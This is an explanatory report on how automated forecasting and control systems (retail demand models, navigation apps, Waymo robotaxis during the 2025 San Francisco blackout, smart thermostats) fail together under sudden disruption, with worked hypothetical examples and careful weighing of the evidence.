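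Walmart described its preparations for Winter Storm Fern to the trade publication Retail Brew, whose article Fortune (2026) republished. The company used past weather to forecast demand, placed ice melt and water near the expected storm, and redirected hundreds of thousands of goods to other distribution centres. Walmart said AI let it place the supplies several days earlier than before. Fortune published the article on 23 January, as the storm was arriving, which was too early to know whether the stock ended up in the right places.

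A winter storm is an easier test for demand models than a pandemic, because Walmart has records of many earlier storms. Even so, Planalytics, which sells weather-based planning to retailers, estimated the rise in sales of heaters, shovels and similar goods at between 50% and 500%. A retailer also needs a weather forecast to act before the snow falls, and the forecasts for PJM's area were too cold for much of the following week. A retail chain using similar forecasts could have overstocked heaters in the same week that PJM scheduled too many power plants.

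## Routing and automated control under sudden disruption

A navigation app or a driverless car acts on its model's output within seconds, usually before anyone has checked it, whereas a retailer whose model forecasts too much demand for heaters may still have time to cancel the order. Such an app or car can also change the conditions it reacts to. For example, an app that sends thousands of drivers down an empty road will fill it.

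In a hypothetical example, a crash has slowed a motorway so that the trip takes 25 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars that choose it in the same half-hour, and 1,000 cars arrive every half-hour. If 300 of them follow an app onto the side road, their trip takes 16 minutes, which is faster than the motorway. If all 1,000 do, it takes 30 minutes. The app then compares the latest times and sends the next 1,000 drivers back to the motorway, which empties the side road, and the cycle starts again. This happens because every copy of the app reacts to the travel times in the same way, even though the times are correct whenever the app reads them. The app could prevent the cycle by splitting drivers between the two roads.

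### Traffic prediction in 2020

Google Maps uses past traffic patterns to predict slowdowns before they start. *Google Maps 101* reports that these patterns had been reliable for most of the 13 years Google had provided traffic data. When lockdowns began in early 2020, traffic worldwide fell by up to 50%. Google later changed its models to prioritize patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. Instacart's switch to ten days of training data followed the same reasoning.

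Favouring recent data helps little at first, as with the electricity models during the lockdowns. If the number of cars on a road at 8 a.m. on Mondays suddenly drops from 1,000 to 500, the average of the last four Mondays is still 875 after the first week.

According to Google's account, traffic changed enough for the company to alter its models, but the account does not include how wrong the predictions had become. Overestimating traffic in a half-empty city does little harm, since drivers arrive earlier than they expected.

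### Empty roads near the 2017 wildfires

A navigation app can also give dangerous directions when its traffic data are correct. In December 2017, at least five wildfires were burning in Southern California. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that Los Angeles police warned drivers about using Google Maps and Waze near the fires. The apps were directing people to roads with light traffic, and Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) explains that those roads were empty because fires were burning nearby.

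On an ordinary evening, an empty road is a fast route. Near a wildfire, it may be empty because residents have fled or police have closed it. This is a concept shift, since the input looks normal but has a different meaning. The navigation apps needed data on where the fires and closures were. A better traffic forecast would not have helped, because there really was little traffic.

The feedback that normally corrects a routing app may also fail near a fire. When drivers follow the app onto an empty road, traffic there slows and the app stops recommending that road. But if drivers turn back when they see flames, the road stays empty and still looks like the best route.

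A Waze spokeswoman said the company had marked about 150 road segments as closed and was in contact with the city's transport department, but that the speed of the fires was causing difficulties (Carrier Management, 2017). An app cannot use a closure until someone reports it, and drivers near a moving fire may not have time to wait.

The evidence for the apps' mistakes is weak because it consists mostly of the police warning and drivers' accounts, such as those in USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017). These cannot show how many routes led towards a fire, or whether drivers without an app chose better ones. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) notes that the police were not alleging a systematic fault. Alphabet owns both Google and Waze, so the reports about both apps do not show that two independent firms made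 the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

The records are much better for the power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

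The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars have no notable problems for several hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
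| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors at a hearing that the trouble came from the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening and from the system's caution at fully dark intersections, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A simple queueing model shows why the trouble was hard to predict from the five quiet hours before it.

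In this invented example, 400 cars are driving in an area without power. Ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. As more traffic signals lose power, each car sends requests more often.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 30 seconds |
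| 16 minutes | 80 | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes |

Up to a point, more requests only keep the assistants busier. Beyond it, cars stop faster than the assistants can release them, until so few are still driving that they send just 20 requests a minute. Doubling the rate at which each moving car needs help, from every 20 minutes to every 10, makes twenty times as many cars stand still. (Random variation would make the delays begin somewhat earlier.)

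Like the reserves that neighbouring grid operators share, a small remote team is enough only while cars need help at different times.

### How much the stopped cars mattered

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area affected by the blackout. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that required someone to move the car. But Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Without the count for a normal Saturday, it is impossible to tell how many the blackout caused.

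SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Another Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. But the hotline had already failed one day in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response.

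Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the number of dark traffic lights, and the city agrees that the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the stalled cars. The ambulance delay is the clearest case of direct harm to emergency services. The records support the claim that the cars worsened the wider congestion, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) notes that Waymo has left out the number of confirmation requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled at intersections while waiting. The alliance's members compete with Waymo, but the criticism is fair because one would need these figures to check the company's explanation.

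### What failed, and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. In the queue example, too, every car follows its instructions correctly. But those instructions determine how often cars request help, so software and staffing cannot be judged separately. The event shows that an automated fleet can overload its human backup, but it is weaker evidence about learned models because Waymo does not say in either of its accounts whether a learned model or a fixed rule controls when a car sends a request.

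By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer requests. In the invented example, halving the requests in the worst case would cut the number of stopped cars from 200 to 10. Without that change, Waymo would need almost twice as many assistants for the same result.

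With fewer checks, a car is also more likely to act on a mistake. The taxi alliance cites social media users who reported seeing Waymo cars drive through dark intersections without stopping. These reports are unverified, but they describe the kind of error the confirmation requests are meant to prevent. A fleet-wide update that makes cars request confirmation too rarely would affect all of them at once.

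The cars can also obstruct each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each one as independent. The power cut caused a common-mode failure by making many cars need confirmation, and each stalled car could then start a small cascade by blocking the cars behind it.

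A setting designed for blackouts does not help with other kinds of disruption. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The immediate causes were different, but each time several cars in one fleet had the same problem at the same time.

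### One fleet or several?

All 829 cars belonged to one company, so the power cut is an example of copies of one system failing together. A competitor with different software might have kept running. At a hearing recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), a judge asked other companies what had happened to their vehicles. Tesla's representative said its cars, which had human drivers, had continued without interruption. Zoox, which was testing driverless vehicles, asked for more time to reply in writing.

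None of these incidents is a documented case of several independent operators' learned controllers failing together. The wildfire reports concern two apps with the same owner. San Francisco had only one large driverless fleet during the power cut, so that event also provides no evidence that independent fleets would have done better.

Separate companies could still share the weakness. Koopman told Fortune that self-driving vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are uncertain. If several fleets do this during one blackout, each company's assistants may be overwhelmed, even if the companies share no software. About 30 companies besides Waymo, Zoox and Tesla had permits to test self-driving vehicles in California in early 2026, according to the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. San Francisco has asked regulators to require joint exercises and emergency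 plans that scale with fleet size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Testing several fleets together would be more useful than testing each one alone, because a company that passes alone might still fail when its competitors' cars are blocking the streets.

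### Thermostats that start together

Smart thermostats can make thousands of homes draw power at the same moment, even though each household controls its own. Many thermostats let the house cool at night and warm it again before people get up. Cornell researchers examined data that Ecobee thermostat owners had agreed to share and found that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than earlier estimates, Utility Dive reports. They attribute the difference to heating systems recovering from automated night-time reductions, which earlier studies had not taken into account.

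The 40% figure comes from comparing one set of data with estimates from other studies, not from comparing similar homes with and without smart thermostats, and people who volunteer their data may not be typical. It also refers to heating demand, much of which is not yet electric. Max Zhang, one of the researchers, said the problem had not arisen yet because there were still relatively few heat pumps. The study is reasonable evidence that automated schedules can coincide, but not that they have caused a grid emergency.

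S&P Global (2022) describes thermostats in one city working "in tandem" because their algorithms turn up the heat before people wake. Timers all set to 6 a.m. would have the same effect without any learning, as do identical factory schedules that households leave unchanged. Thermostats that learned each household's routine might even spread the load if people got up at different times. To find out whether learning adds to the peak, researchers would have to compare similar homes with the learning feature switched on and off.

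Suppose 1,000 heat pumps use 3 kW each and must run half the time to keep houses warm, so their demand averages 1.5 MW. If they all start warming cold houses at 6 a.m., demand jumps to 3 MW. If the starts are instead spread evenly over two hours and each heat pump needs half an hour to catch up, demand peaks at about 1.9 MW. In a severe freeze, all of them may have to run continuously, and then demand is 3 MW whatever the schedule. Synchronised settings therefore matter most on ordinary cold mornings, and less in the extreme cold that caused trouble in Texas and the Southeast.

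Utilities sometimes pay customers for permission to adjust their thermostats when power is short. When the adjustment period ends, many thermostats reset together and cause a second surge in demand, known as snapback. Canary Media's *Fine-tuning how homes can help the grid as ‘virtual power plants’* quotes an engineer in the business who says this second peak can cause grid problems too. If an operator ends the adjustments before supply has recovered, it may only postpone the shortage.

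Controllers that respond to prices can produce a similar surge without a common schedule. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) used a simulation to compared households that each optimised their heating separately with households that followed a coordinated strategy. The separate controllers all used the same electricity prices, so they heated at the same times and total demand oscillated strongly. Their choices could also distort those prices, much as the drivers in the first example filled the side road. Coordination spread the heating out. This is evidence that the feedback can occur, though it comes from a simulation in which the researchers were testing their own remedy. Controllers that optimise against a shared price can produce the feedback even if they do not learn.

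Zhang thinks exact synchronisation is easy to fix. At Cornell's graduate housing, heat pumps start after a random delay, which prevents large surges. He worries more about where the power for so many heat pumps will come from on winter mornings, when solar output is low, and recommends insulating buildings much better.
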